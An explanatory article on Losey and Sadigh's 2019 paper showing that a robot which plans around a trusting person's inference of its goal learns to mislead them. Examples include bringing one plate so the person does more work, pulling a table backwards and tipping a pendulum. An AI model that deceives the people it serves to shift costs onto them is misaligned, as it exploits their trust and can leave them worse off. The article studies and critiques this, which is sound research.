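# Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust: the 2019 paper by Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh

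## The setting: a robot that knows both goals and a person who knows one

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, a 2019 paper on human-robot interaction by Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh, considers a person who doesn't know a robot's goal and must work it out by watching the robot. Using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, Losey and Sadigh show that a robot that plans around this way of learning can gain by misleading the person. The deception can result from the robot pursuing its own objective, without anyone programming it to deceive.

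The paper's running example involves a dinner table. A person sends a robot to the kitchen for two plates, and the robot comes back with one. The person assumes that the robot acts sensibly given its goal, concludes that it must have a strong reason to avoid carrying several plates at once, and goes to get the other plate. The robot could have carried both, but it brought one so that the person would draw this conclusion and take over some of the work. The person has learned what the paper calls "the objective the robot has chosen to convey".

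The mistake depends on trust, which Losey and Sadigh use to mean the person's assumption that the robot acts only to achieve its objective and not to influence what the person believes. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since someone can trust a robot in this sense and still think it is weak or clumsy, as the person at the table now does.

Losey and Sadigh were then in Stanford University's Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group. Losey was a postdoctoral scholar there, according to Virginia Tech, where he has been an assistant professor since 2020. The paper appeared at the 2019 IEEE/RSJ International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), on pages 7001 to 7008 of the proceedings. Losey and Sadigh present the misleading behaviour largely as useful. A rehabilitation robot that helps too much leaves the patient with little to do, and a robot that can get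 the patient to make an effort would avoid that.

### Reading goals from actions

The idea that people treat robots as rational comes from research on how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer an agent's goal by working backwards from its actions. The observer has a rough idea of how a sensible agent would pursue each possible goal, and judges which goal best explains the agent's moves, taking into account how likely each goal was to begin with. In three experiments, participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged a figure's goal while it moved, judged it in retrospect, or predicted what it would do next. The results supported the proposal that people make approximately rational inferences of this kind, at least for such simplified displays. Unlike the figures in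 the mazes, Losey and Sadigh's robot has a stake in what the person watching it concludes.

Earlier research on trust in robots mostly addressed people relying on a machine too much or too little. In the work that Losey and Sadigh call most relevant to theirs, a robot and a person clear a table of water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass, and the person can step in whenever the robot reaches for something. In the extended version of that work, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had the robot estimate the person's trust and plan around it. It moved the plastic bottles first, to build confidence, and left the glass until later. When the robot was likely to drop the glass, the plan could include fumbling a bottle on purpose so that an overconfident person would intervene in time. The staged failure influences the person by misleading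 them, but the person and the robot share one measure of success. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that people do not expect deliberate deception and that their trust depends mainly on how able the robot seems. Losey and Sadigh allow the two objectives to differ, so a belief that helps the robot may harm the person.

### The game

The model has two players. At each timestep t both observe the state of the world x(t), for instance the number of plates on the table, and then act simultaneously. The robot takes action u_r(t), the person takes action u_h(t), and a function f gives the next state:

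x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_r(t), u_h(t))

Play starts at t = 0 and stops at t = H, a finite horizon. Each player collects a reward at every step and tries to make the sum as large as possible. Writing U_r and U_h for the two whole sequences of actions, the sums are:

R_r(x(0), U_r, U_h, θ_r) = Σ r_r(x(t), u_r(t), u_h(t), θ_r)

R_h(x(0), U_r, U_h, θ_h) = Σ r_h(x(t), u_r(t), u_h(t), θ_h)

with both sums running from t = 0 to H. The parameters θ_r and θ_h stand for the objectives of the robot and the person. In the plate example and in a later simulation of pushing a table, they say how heavily each player counts its own effort. Both rewards depend on both players' actions, so each has an interest in what the other does.

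The robot knows both θ_r and θ_h. The person knows θ_h, but knows only the probability distribution D from which θ_r is drawn. In much of robotics, the person instead knows something that the robot must learn. In imitation learning, an expert human shows the robot what to do, and in assistance games, the robot has to find out what the person wants.

The person starts from D and holds a belief b(θ_r), a probability for each objective the robot might have. After each robot action the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

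new b(θ_r) ∝ old b(θ_r) × P(u_r(t) | what has happened so far, θ_h, θ_r)

The person considers an objective more probable if a robot with that objective would have been likely to act as this one just did. The formula doesn't specify how the person calculates the likelihood P. To judge how likely a robot that hates carrying is to carry one plate, the person needs a theory of how robots choose their actions, and Losey and Sadigh's models of the person differ in which theory they assign to the person.

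### Four models of the person

The robot always chooses U_r to maximise R_r under its true objective θ_r, given a prediction of how the person will respond. Losey and Sadigh compare four predictions.

The *Nash robot* acts as if the person already knew θ_r. With both objectives in the open, the two can settle into a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither gains by changing only its own. Call the robot's half N_r and the person's half N_h:

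N_r(θ_r, θ_h) = the U_r that maximises R_r(x(0), U_r, N_h(θ_r, θ_h), θ_r)

N_h(θ_r, θ_h) = the U_h that maximises R_h(x(0), N_r(θ_r, θ_h), U_h, θ_h)

The person does not actually know θ_r, so this robot gives up any advantage it could have gained from their ignorance. Losey and Sadigh therefore also call it conservative. They assume throughout that an equilibrium without randomised moves exists and that, if there are several, both players follow the same one.

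The *Optimistic robot* goes to the other extreme. It picks any objective it likes, say φ, and assumes that the person takes φ for the truth:

predicted response = the U_h that maximises R_h(x(0), N_r(φ, θ_h), U_h, θ_h)

This formula does not specify how the person came to believe φ. The robot does not have to act as if it had that objective, and its actions cannot reveal to the person if it has a different one.

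The *Bayesian robot* faces a rational person, who is unsure of θ_r and knows exactly how the robot operates. This person realises that the robot knows their belief b and takes it into account. Calling the two halves of the solution B_r and B_h:

B_h(b, θ_h) = the U_h that maximises the average of R_h(x(0), B_r(θ, θ_h), U_h, θ_h), with θ weighted by b

The *Trust robot* faces a person who is just as unsure of θ_r and averages over the possibilities in the same way, but who assumes that the robot behaves like a Nash robot:

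T_h(b, θ_h) = the U_h that maximises the average of R_h(x(0), N_r(θ, θ_h), U_h, θ_h), with θ weighted by b

The last two formulas differ only in the robot policy the person assumes when interpreting an action, which is B_r in one and N_r in the other. On seeing the robot bring one plate, the trusting person asks which objectives would lead a robot to do that if it gave no thought to what people might infer. The obvious answer is a fairly high cost of carrying. The rational person asks which objectives would lead a robot that knows it is being watched to bring one plate. They have to consider that the robot may have a much lower cost of carrying and be bringing one plate to influence what they infer, so the action is weaker evidence of a high cost. This difference in interpretation accounts for everything the Trust robot gains over a robot facing a rational person, and in one version of the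 plate game it leaves the trusting person worse off.

Losey and Sadigh model people as trusting because real people are not completely rational, and they offer trust as a simpler substitute for full rationality. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, had described nearly the same two-player game and given three objections to assuming that people solve it: the computation is intractable; when the objectives differ there are many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person is using; and even without those difficulties, the assumption would poorly describe how people make everyday decisions. The trusting model only partly meets these objections. The trusting person no longer reasons about a robot that reasons about their beliefs, but is still supposed to know what a Nash robot would do under every possible objective, which is a lot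 to expect in an everyday task like laying a table. Losey and Sadigh accept that computing these equilibria quickly becomes infeasible in large problems, and suggest modeling a "trusting but myopic" person next.

### From a game to a planning problem

The trusting model also makes the robot's problem much easier to solve. In the Bayesian game, the person's best response depends on the robot's strategy and the robot's strategy depends on the person's response, so the two must be solved for together. The trusting person instead responds to N_r, the behaviour of an imagined robot, which the real robot can work out in advance without reference to its own plans.

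Losey and Sadigh use this to rewrite the game as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent planning ahead. Such a process needs a state that carries enough information for the agent's next action to settle what happens next, or at least the odds of it. The number of plates on the table is not enough, since two people looking at the same table may think differently of the robot and act differently. So the authors enlarge the state to

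s = (x, θ_h, b)

the state of the world, the person's objective and the person's current belief.

The robot can predict the person's next action from s. Using the known θ_h, it solves for the Nash equilibrium under every objective θ it might have, which gives the behaviour the person would expect in each case. It weights these cases by b and finds the sequence of human actions with the highest expected reward. The action for the current timestep is the prediction. Repeating the calculation for every possible s gives a complete rule for how the person behaves.

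The world moves according to f, θ_h stays constant, and b changes according to the person's learning rule, which is Bayes' rule or, in the table simulation, a simpler correction of a single best guess. The next s therefore depends only on the current s and u_r, so the robot can treat the person as part of the environment and use existing planning methods. Since b is part of the state, the robot can plan actions that change it. An action that sets back the immediate task is worth taking if the resulting belief leads to enough reward later, so the robot needs no separate bonus for communicating.

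This works only because the robot can keep track of b. Chen and colleagues treated trust as hidden, so their robot had to estimate it from behaviour, which required a partially observable model, a harder kind. Losey and Sadigh's robot has the person's objective, starting belief and learning rule from the start, and both players see every action, but no robot outside a simulation has all of this information.

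Losey and Sadigh call the resulting interaction *underactuated*. Control engineers use the word for a system whose controller cannot drive every part directly. For example, a cart with a pole hinged on top may have a motor for the wheels but none for the pole, so the controller can move the pole only by moving the cart. Similarly, the robot cannot directly control u_h, but it can influence u_h by changing s, on which u_h depends. The person carries one plate if the robot brings only the other, and none if the robot brings both.

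The robot receives a model of the person and computes the best course of action based on that model. Only the person learns, and the robot's plan exploits how they learn. The robot has no way to find out if the model is wrong.

### Influence through action, before and since

Sadigh had already studied underactuated interaction with cars. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave a self-driving car a model of how human drivers respond to it. The planner then produced recognisable driving behaviours that nobody had coded in, such as merging in front of a driver to slow them down and backing up slightly at an intersection so that the other car would go first. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, explicitly described the interaction as an underactuated dynamical system.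 The human drivers in this model react to what the car does but don't infer its goal.

Research on transparency brought in people's beliefs about the robot. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) also modelled how people infer an objective from behaviour, and used the model to choose driving scenes that would teach people the robot's true objective. A car merging into an empty lane reveals little, while a car cutting in front of another shows how it trades safety against speed. The robot in that study picks examples to maximise the probability that the person assigns to its real objective. If a robot used the same sort of model to maximise its own reward instead, it would be honest only when honesty increased that reward. Dragan had noted in 2017 that researchers were still adding the incentive to communicate by hand, and that it ought to emerge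 from the robot optimising its own reward. Losey and Sadigh's Trust robot communicates without the added incentive, but some of what it communicates is false.

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa had already designed robot movements to conceal a robot's goal in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014). Their robot was meant to deceive, whereas Losey and Sadigh's robot is meant to get plates onto the table efficiently.

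Losey has continued this research at Virginia Tech. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), which he wrote with Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, counts a robot as influencing a person only when it changes the person's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's own reward. The paper distinguishes influence by design, such as through a robot's appearance or posture, from influence by action, which is the kind studied in the 2019 paper. It also reports that existing methods lose their effect over repeated interactions because they assume a person will keep responding in the same way. In its studies, people changed their behaviour during the first few interactions, then adapted to avoid or ignore the robot. The trusting person in the 2019 paper updates a belief about the robot's objective but never revises the assumption that the robot is not trying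 to influence them.

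## The plate-carrying game: what trust costs the person

To measure what a person loses by trusting a robot, Losey and Sadigh turn the dinner-table example into a small numerical game. A robot and a person set a table over two timesteps, t = 0 and t = 1. At each timestep, each can bring zero, one or two plates. Both are rewarded for getting plates on the table, and each does better when the other carries them.

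### Rules and rewards

Carrying u plates in one timestep takes θ_r × u² effort for the robot and θ_h × u² for the person, so carrying two plates takes four times as much effort as carrying one. At the end, each player receives a reward equal to the number of plates on the table, whoever brought them.

The players also cannot carry plates in the same timestep. Losey and Sadigh enforce this by subtracting α × u_r × u_h from both rewards and letting α go to infinity. They describe the ban as a simplification, but without it the robot would gain nothing by misleading the person. Each plate adds 1 to both rewards no matter how many are already there, so without the ban each player's best choice would depend only on how heavily its own reward penalizes effort. The person's belief about the robot would not affect what the person did.

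The paper works through one case with θ_r = 0.2 and θ_h = 0.25. The Nash robot, which acts as if the person knew its objective, brings two plates in each timestep. This puts four plates on the table, so the robot receives 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 and the person, who carried nothing, receives 4. The Trust robot, which plans around a person who takes its actions at face value, brings one plate and then stops. The person brings two in the second timestep, so the robot receives 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person receives 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

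The results for all four robots are below. The prior is the distribution D from which the person believes the robot's effort cost was drawn. The Boltzmann prior favours low costs.

| Robot | Prior | Robot's plates (t = 0, 1) | Person's plates (t = 0, 1) | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | none needed | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | none needed | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
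| Bayesian | uniform, 0 to 1.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trust | uniform, 0 to 1.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Bayesian | Boltzmann | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trust | Boltzmann | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

By misleading the person instead of carrying everything, the robot raises its own reward by 0.4 and lowers the person's by 2. The robot saves 1.4 in effort but loses 1 because there are three plates on the table instead of four. The person loses 1 for the same missing plate and another 1 in effort. The deception shifts work to the person and also reduces their combined reward from 6.4 to 4.8.

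The Optimistic robot plans on a reward of 4 because it assumes that the person already believes the robot's cost is above 1 and so will carry plates from the start. If the person instead waited during the first timestep, saw no plates arrive and then brought two, the robot would receive 2, less than the 2.4 it could earn by doing all the work. The Trust robot brings one plate because it takes into account that the person needs evidence before changing their mind.

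### When one plate is worth bringing

When a robot acts openly and expects no help in a timestep, its first plate adds 1 to its reward and brings a penalty of θ_r. A second plate adds another 1 but raises the penalty by 3θ_r, to 4θ_r. The robot therefore brings two plates if θ_r is below 1/3, one if θ_r is between 1/3 and 1, and none if θ_r is above 1. With θ_r = 0.2, it would bring two.

A robot that expects the person to believe it makes a different comparison. If it brings one plate and the person then brings two, it receives 3 − θ_r. If it carries everything, it receives 4 − 8θ_r. The first is larger when

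3 − θ_r > 4 − 8θ_r, that is, when θ_r > 1/7.

The upper limit is still 1, because a robot with a higher cost does better by bringing nothing and letting the person bring two plates. Robots with costs between 1/7 and 1 therefore bring one plate. Those with costs above 1/3 would have brought one anyway, so they mislead nobody, but those with costs between 1/7 and 1/3 hold back a second plate they would otherwise have carried.

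Holding back is risky if the robot is unsure how the person will respond. Suppose the robot with θ_r = 0.2 brings one plate and the person doesn't take over. The robot's best remaining move is to bring two plates itself, which leaves it with 3 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 2. It receives 2.8 if the person responds as planned, 2 if not, and 2.4 if it never holds back. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the person is more than 50% likely to take over. Losey and Sadigh's robot doesn't face this risk because its model predicts the person's response exactly.

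### What the person concludes from one plate

Suppose the person starts with the uniform prior, under which every cost from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely. The trusting person assumes that the robot acts openly, so one plate means a cost between 1/3 and 1, which averages to 2/3. The rational person knows that robots with costs as low as 1/7 would also bring one plate if they expected it to work, and averages over the wider range to get 4/7. Both estimates are far above the true cost of 0.2, and above 1/3, the point beyond which Losey and Sadigh have the person take over.

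The rational person therefore carries two plates and gets a reward of 2, the same as the trusting person. Under this prior, they know there is a 2/9 chance that a robot bringing one plate is holding back, but they cannot tell whether this robot is doing so. Losey and Sadigh say early in the paper that a rational person is "always reluctant to carry a plate", which does not fit their result for the uniform prior.

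Economists have studied a similar problem between planners and firms. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, considered a planner who doesn't know how productive a firm is and revises the firm's incentives after seeing its output. Firms underproduce at first so that the planner won't demand more later, much as the robot brings one plate to avoid carrying four. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found that this effect leads to much pooling, meaning that agents of differing ability behave alike and so conceal who is more able. The planner in this literature is not naive, but still can't simply infer ability from output. The planner can, however, offer terms that encourage a firm to reveal how productive it is, whereas the person in the plate game has no control over the robot's rewards.

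Sophistication helps a person more when they can work back from an exaggerated signal to the truth. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) studies senders who give biased reports to receivers, some of whom take the reports literally and are deceived. When the reported quantity has no upper limit, a sophisticated receiver can recover the truth because each true value leads to a different report. The plate robot has only three possible actions, and every robot with a cost between 1/7 and 1 chooses the same one. The rational person can lower their estimate to allow for bluffing, but they cannot recover the robot's actual cost.

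### When rationality protects

Rationality makes a difference under the Boltzmann prior. Losey and Sadigh give the prior's parameter, a = 0.1, but not its formula. A probability proportional to exp(−θ/0.1) reproduces their figure for the trusting person. Under this prior, the person starts out about 96% sure that the robot's cost is below 1/3.

That confidence doesn't help the trusting person. They believe a robot with a cost below 1/3 would never bring a single plate, so when it brings one, they rule out that whole range, where they had placed 96% of their belief. They average over the remaining range, from 1/3 to 1, and estimate the cost at 0.43. This is above 1/3, so they take over.

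The rational person still considers costs between 1/7 and 1/3 possible after seeing one plate. Since the prior heavily favours low costs, about 85% of the remaining probability lies in that range. Losey and Sadigh report a mean estimate of 0.22. Direct calculation with the formula above gives about 0.24, and the paper does not explain the difference, but both are well below 1/3, so the person does not take over. The robot expects this and brings two plates in each timestep, and the person receives 4 instead of 2. A trusting person therefore receives 2 less than a rational one under the Boltzmann prior and the same amount under the uniform one. To avoid the loss, the person needs to know that the robot may be influencing them and have good reason to expect that carrying is easy for it.

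Losey and Sadigh's argument for the Boltzmann case leaves one step unresolved. The estimate of 0.22 or 0.24 assumes that robots with costs from 1/7 to 1/3 bring one plate so that the person will believe their cost is above 1/3. If the person never believes this, these robots have no reason to bring one plate. But then any robot that still brings one plate probably does have a cost above 1/3, and the person should believe it. A full solution would have to resolve this circularity, perhaps with a person who takes over only some of the time. A person who took over half the time would already remove any gain for the robot with θ_r = 0.2.

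### Who carries by default

The person's loss of 2 is relative to an outcome in which the robot carries all the plates. Losey and Sadigh assume that, when both costs are below 1/3, the players follow the Nash equilibrium with this outcome, and they call the assumption conservative. It is an equilibrium because the person cannot gain by carrying plates at the same time as the robot, which brings an infinite penalty, and the robot cannot gain by bringing fewer plates if the person brings none.

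The same reasoning works with the roles reversed. If the person brings two plates in each timestep, the robot cannot gain by joining in. The person cannot gain by carrying less either, since θ_h = 0.25 is also below 1/3. The players can also take turns, with one bringing two plates in the first timestep and the other bringing two in the second. Under full information and with each player's moves fixed in advance, these are the only equilibria without randomised moves:

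| Who carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward | Person's loss if the outcome changes to the misleading one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot both times | 2.4 | 4 | 2 |
| One each, in either order | 3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Person both times | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The robot gains from misleading the person only because the game's default is the arrangement that is best for the person. Misleading the person earns the robot 2.8, compared with 2.4 under that default and 3.2 or 4 under other arrangements. If the two were already taking turns, the robot would do better to bring its two plates honestly and let the person bring the other two.

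The choice of equilibrium also affects how the person should respond when the robot brings one plate. Suppose they think the robot will carry again if they wait. A robot with a cost between 1/3 and 1 would bring one more plate, giving the person a reward of 2 for no effort. Taking over would also give them 3 − 1 = 2, so the trusting person is indifferent at θ_h = 0.25. The rational person with a uniform prior would do better to wait, since there is a 2/9 chance that the robot would bring two more plates, so waiting gives an average reward of about 2.2. For the misleading plan to work as the paper describes, the person must believe both that carrying is hard for the robot and that the second timestep is their own turn to carry.

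Losey and Sadigh assume that the person and the robot share an equilibrium, but acknowledge that this does not always hold and that a complete solution must also account for uncertainty about strategy. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, call this the strategy alignment problem and note that players acting on different equilibria may all incur high costs. In the plate game, neither the person nor the robot would carry any plates if each expected the other to do it, and both would incur the infinite penalty if each expected to do the carrying. Peters and colleagues' robot infers which equilibrium people are following and adapts to it, which reduced the cost for every player in their navigation simulations.

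Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, studied a task closer to carrying plates. A robot arm and a person's arm each move an object through a shared space, and a collision has infinite cost. They found several equilibria, which differ in whether the robot or the person finishes first. Their robot combines its observations of the person's behaviour with a social norm that whoever has the shorter clear path goes first. With simulated people who were defensive, selfish or norm-following, it had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative they tested.

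These methods let the robot learn who is likely to give way, but people also learn this about robots. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) note in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* that drivers often refuse to let a hesitant robot car merge. Similarly, the robot could end up always carrying the plates because people have learned that it will.

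## Two experiments: pushing a table and balancing a pendulum

After the plate game, in which the person's response is calculated, Losey and Sadigh ran two experiments. In the first, a simulated robot and a simulated person pushed a table to a goal. In the second, ten volunteers balanced a pendulum alongside a virtual robot. In both, the Trust robot first worked against the task, pulling the table away from the goal or tipping the pendulum over.

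### The table and its costs

The table moves along a line. Its state has two parts, the position p relative to the goal and the velocity v. It starts at rest at p = −1, and the goal is at 0. In each timestep of length Δ the two forces add up and the state changes as follows:

p(t+1) = p(t) + Δ × v(t)

v(t+1) = (1 − cΔ/m) × v(t) + (Δ/m) × (u_r(t) + u_h(t))

Here m is the table's mass and c measures friction. Losey and Sadigh set m = 0.5 kg, c = 1 and Δ = 0.5 seconds, which makes the factor in front of v(t) zero. The table therefore keeps none of its speed from one timestep to the next. Pulling it away from the goal doesn't help it move toward the goal faster later, and someone has to undo that movement.

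After 10 seconds, or 20 timesteps, each player's cost (the negative of its reward) is:

robot's cost = p(H)² + v(H)² + θ_r × Δ × Σ u_r(t)²

person's cost = p(H)² + v(H)² + θ_h × Δ × Σ u_h(t)²

Both players give equal weight to bringing the table to rest at the goal. They differ only in the weight they give to avoiding effort. In each trial, Losey and Sadigh drew the robot's weight, θ_r, from a normal distribution around 5 and the person's, θ_h, from one around 1, so the robot's was typically five times the person's. The person, however, started with an estimate of θ_r between 0.05 and 0.15, and so believed that the robot gave almost no weight to avoiding effort. Losey and Sadigh chose these values to study people who underestimate this weight.

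That belief has a large effect on how hard the person pushes. Suppose θ_r = 5 and θ_h = 1, and each player fixes its pushes in advance. In equilibrium, each then pushes with a constant force in inverse proportion to its own effort cost. Solving the game with the published settings gives the following plans for the person:

| Person's estimate of θ_r | Share of the pushing they expect from the robot | Force they plan to apply (newtons) |
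|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.009 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 5 (the truth) | 17% | 0.081 |
| extremely high | 0% | 0.095 |

In the simulation, the players keep adjusting their forces to the table's position. This makes the division of labour more unequal, because each player can count on the other to make up for a missed push.

### How the simulated person learns

The simulated person holds a single estimate of θ_r, written θ̂, instead of a probability for every possible value. After each robot action, they compare it with what a Nash robot with objective θ̂ would have done, and shift θ̂ to reduce the mismatch:

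new θ̂ = old θ̂ − η × the slope of |N_r(θ, θ_h) − u_r(t)| with respect to θ, taken at θ̂

This is gradient descent, the standard method of reducing an error in small steps. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps, and Losey and Sadigh tried values of 0, 2.5, 5, 10 and 20. Their paper has a plus sign before η, but descent requires a minus, and only a minus produces the learning they describe. If the robot pushes less than expected, the person concludes that the robot puts more weight on avoiding effort than they thought.

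Because the rule uses the absolute difference, the size of a correction does not depend on how far the robot fell short. In a single timestep, a pull away from the goal shifts the estimate no more than a weak push would. Pulls have more effect over time. Weak pushes stop raising the estimate once the person expects them, but further pulls keep raising it because no Nash robot would ever pull the table away. A pull also leaves the table farther from the goal, where the person expects a larger force from the robot and the next correction is larger.

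The extra distance after a pull also makes the person push harder, even if their estimate stays the same, because their force in equilibrium is proportional to the table's distance from the goal.

### Lower costs for both

The Nash and Optimistic robots always pushed the table towards the goal. The Trust robot first pulled it away, the person's estimate rose, and the person took over most of the work. At every learning rate, the Trust robot had a lower cost than the other two robots. The person's cost was lower as well.

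In the plate game, the robot gained by saving effort and accepting a table with fewer plates. Here it applied more total force than the Nash or Optimistic robot, but it did better overall because the table ended up closest to the goal.

The person's gain makes sense because they start with a wrong estimate of θ_r. A Nash robot with θ_r = 5 leaves most of the pushing to the person, acting as if the person knew its objective. The person thinks θ_r is about 0.1 and so leaves most of the pushing to the robot. With the fixed plans in the table above, the two would begin with about a quarter of the force that the true equilibrium requires. The resulting error counts against both players, so both benefit if the person's estimate is corrected early.

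But changing the person's mind cannot explain all of the robot's advantage. The tested learning rates included η = 0, at which the person never learns. Any advantage at that rate must come from predicting the person's actions correctly, which the Nash and Optimistic robots fail to do.

Losey and Sadigh also measured the share of each robot's effort spent pushing the table away from the goal, and called these pushes communicative. Only the Trust robot made any, and their share fell as the person's learning rate rose, since a fast learner needs fewer of them. The measure is based on the direction of a push and does not directly capture its effect on the person's estimate. The Nash and Optimistic robots therefore scored zero, even though they also raised that estimate by pushing weakly.

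### Misleading or teaching?

Losey and Sadigh say the pulling misled the person into believing that the robot was "uninterested in the goal". But the simulated person's only belief about the robot is the estimate θ̂, which started at about a fiftieth of the true value, θ_r. As long as the estimate stays below θ_r, every increase makes it more accurate. In the plate game, by contrast, the person's estimate ended at two to three times the robot's real cost.

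The learning rule comes from research on teaching. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied a teacher who gives examples one at a time to a learner that improves step by step, choosing them so that the learner reaches the right answer quickly. The teacher that *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers* (2020) calls omniscient knows both the correct model and the student's initial one. The Trust robot has equivalent knowledge, but it stops when changing the person's mind further would no longer raise its reward, rather than when the person has learned the right answer.

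Whether the robot pushed the person's estimate past the true value therefore matters for calling it deceptive. Losey and Sadigh report that the Trust robot produced the highest estimate of the three robots, but do not say whether that estimate exceeded θ_r. The learning rule would allow it to, but the robot would have had little to gain. With fixed plans, raising a person's estimate from 0.1 to the true value of 5 multiplies their force by more than eight, to about 85% of what they would apply if they expected no help at all.

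Most of the benefit in this simulation thus seems to come from correcting the person's mistaken estimate of θ_r. The method is odd, though, because the person reaches a better estimate by misreading the pull as the honest behaviour of a robot that penalises effort. An honest robot with θ_r = 5 would have pushed gently towards the goal. A robot that announced θ_r at the start could have given the person the right estimate without moving the table backwards. Losey and Sadigh did not test one, so the simulation doesn't show whether the Trust robot's method is better for the person than being told the truth. It also leaves out people who start with an accurate estimate, for whom any increase would be an error.

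### When the person does not learn as assumed

All of this relies on the robot having the right model of the person. Losey and Sadigh tested the Trust robot with two kinds of simulated people who did not fit that model, while the robot still assumed a learning rate of 5, 10 or 20. One kind, called Fixed, never changes their estimate of the robot's objective and always plays the equilibrium for that estimate. The other, called Predict, ignores objectives, assumes that the robot will repeat its latest action for the next several timesteps, and responds to that.

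With these people, the Trust robot could do worse than the Nash and Optimistic robots. If the person draws no conclusion from a pull, the robot has spent effort moving the table the wrong way and must then help bring it back. Assuming a higher learning rate reduced this loss, because a robot that expects a fast learner pulls less. Losey and Sadigh therefore recommend that a robot unsure of a person's trust start by assuming a high learning rate.

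This advice is sensible for keeping costs down, but it works by making the robot act less on its theory of the person. The robot could check that theory fairly easily in this task, because it sees every push, and a person who has raised their estimate should push harder than one who has not.

A Fixed person disregards what the robot does, and a Predict person takes it as a forecast. Neither suspects the robot of acting to influence them. The table simulation does not include the rational person from the plate game, who considers that possibility.

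### Ten people and a pendulum

For the study with real people, Losey and Sadigh used CartPole, a task from the OpenAI Gym test collection in which a pole, or inverted pendulum, is hinged on top of a simulated cart. Participants moved the cart left and right with a keyboard to keep the pole from falling. A virtual robot also pushed the cart, and it took over the balancing whenever the person stopped pressing keys.

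The ten volunteers, seven men and three women, were between 18 and 29 years old. After practising without the robot, each completed five trials with a Nash robot and five with a Trust robot. Half worked with the Trust robot first, so that practice or fatigue would not favour either robot.

The Nash robot always applied u_r = −sign(φ), where φ is the pendulum's angle from vertical. This is a fixed-size push toward upright. The Trust robot began each task with u_r = sign(φ), which pushes the pendulum further from upright. The person wanted the pendulum upright, and the robot's objective rewarded that, but it also rewarded the robot for getting the person involved.

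Losey and Sadigh counted the pendulum as upright until it was horizontal, and measured human effort as the percentage of timesteps in which the person pressed a key. With the Trust robot, the pendulum was upright less of the time (t(9) = 3.1, p < .05) and people put in more effort (t(9) = 4.8, p < .001). The t statistic compares the average difference between the two robots with how much that difference varies from person to person. The 9 in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which is one less than the number of people.

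Ten is a small sample even for this field. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, reviewed meta-analyses of studies with people and robots and found median sample sizes between 21 and 37, which they considered too small to detect modest effects reliably. Small studies that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. But every volunteer in the pendulum study used both robots, which removes much of the variation between people. The t values imply differences of about 1.0 and 1.5 standard deviations. A study of ten people can detect effects of that size, and it would be surprising if tipping the pendulum did not change how often they pressed the keys.

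### Why did people work harder?

Losey and Sadigh attribute the extra effort to what people came to believe about the robot, but the study does not isolate that cause. Anyone who wants the pendulum upright has to respond when it starts to fall, whatever they think the robot is trying to do. A gust of wind would also have made people press the keys more often. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters could have told some volunteers exactly what the robot was doing and why, then tipped the pendulum in the same way. The reported measure covers the whole trial, but they could also have looked at the later part separately, because a changed belief should keep people working after the robot has stopped interfering.

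The Trust robot in this study did not plan, either. It followed a rule that Losey and Sadigh wrote by hand and describe as inspired by their trusting model, without estimating the person's belief or solving the game from the earlier sections. Neither experiment shows a robot discovering how to mislead a real person. In the table simulation, the robot calculated that pulling was worthwhile, but the person was simulated. In the pendulum study, the volunteers were real, but the researchers had decided in advance that the robot would tip the pendulum.

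The outcome was also worse by the person's own standard than in the table simulation. The volunteers worked harder, and the pendulum spent less time upright. If they disliked effort and cared only about balancing, both changes left them worse off, much like the trusting person with the plates.

### What participants thought of the robot

After using the robots, participants rated their agreement with six statements on a seven-point scale. Each of three topics had two statements, worded in opposite directions. Higher averages in the table mean more agreement with the positive statement.

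| Topic | Positive version | Nash | Trust | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | I could tell what the robot wanted to achieve | 5.45 | 5.05 | t(19) = 0.9, p = .38 |
| Objective | The robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright | 5.60 | 3.45 | t(19) = 4.5, p < .001 |
| Adaptation | I adapted over time to the robot's actions | 3.75 | 5.10 | t(19) = 3.0, p < .01 |

Losey and Sadigh conclude that the Trust robot misled people, who felt they understood it but wrongly believed that its goal was not to keep the pendulum upright. The ratings only partly support this, because the average of 3.45 is just slightly below the midpoint of 4. That suggests doubt or disagreement among participants more than a firm belief that the robot's goal was to make the pendulum fall.

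The belief was also partly correct. The second statement about objectives, which was reverse-worded, was that the robot had a different objective from the participant's. This was true, since the robot's objective included getting the participant to do the balancing, but the survey counted agreement as evidence of having been misled.

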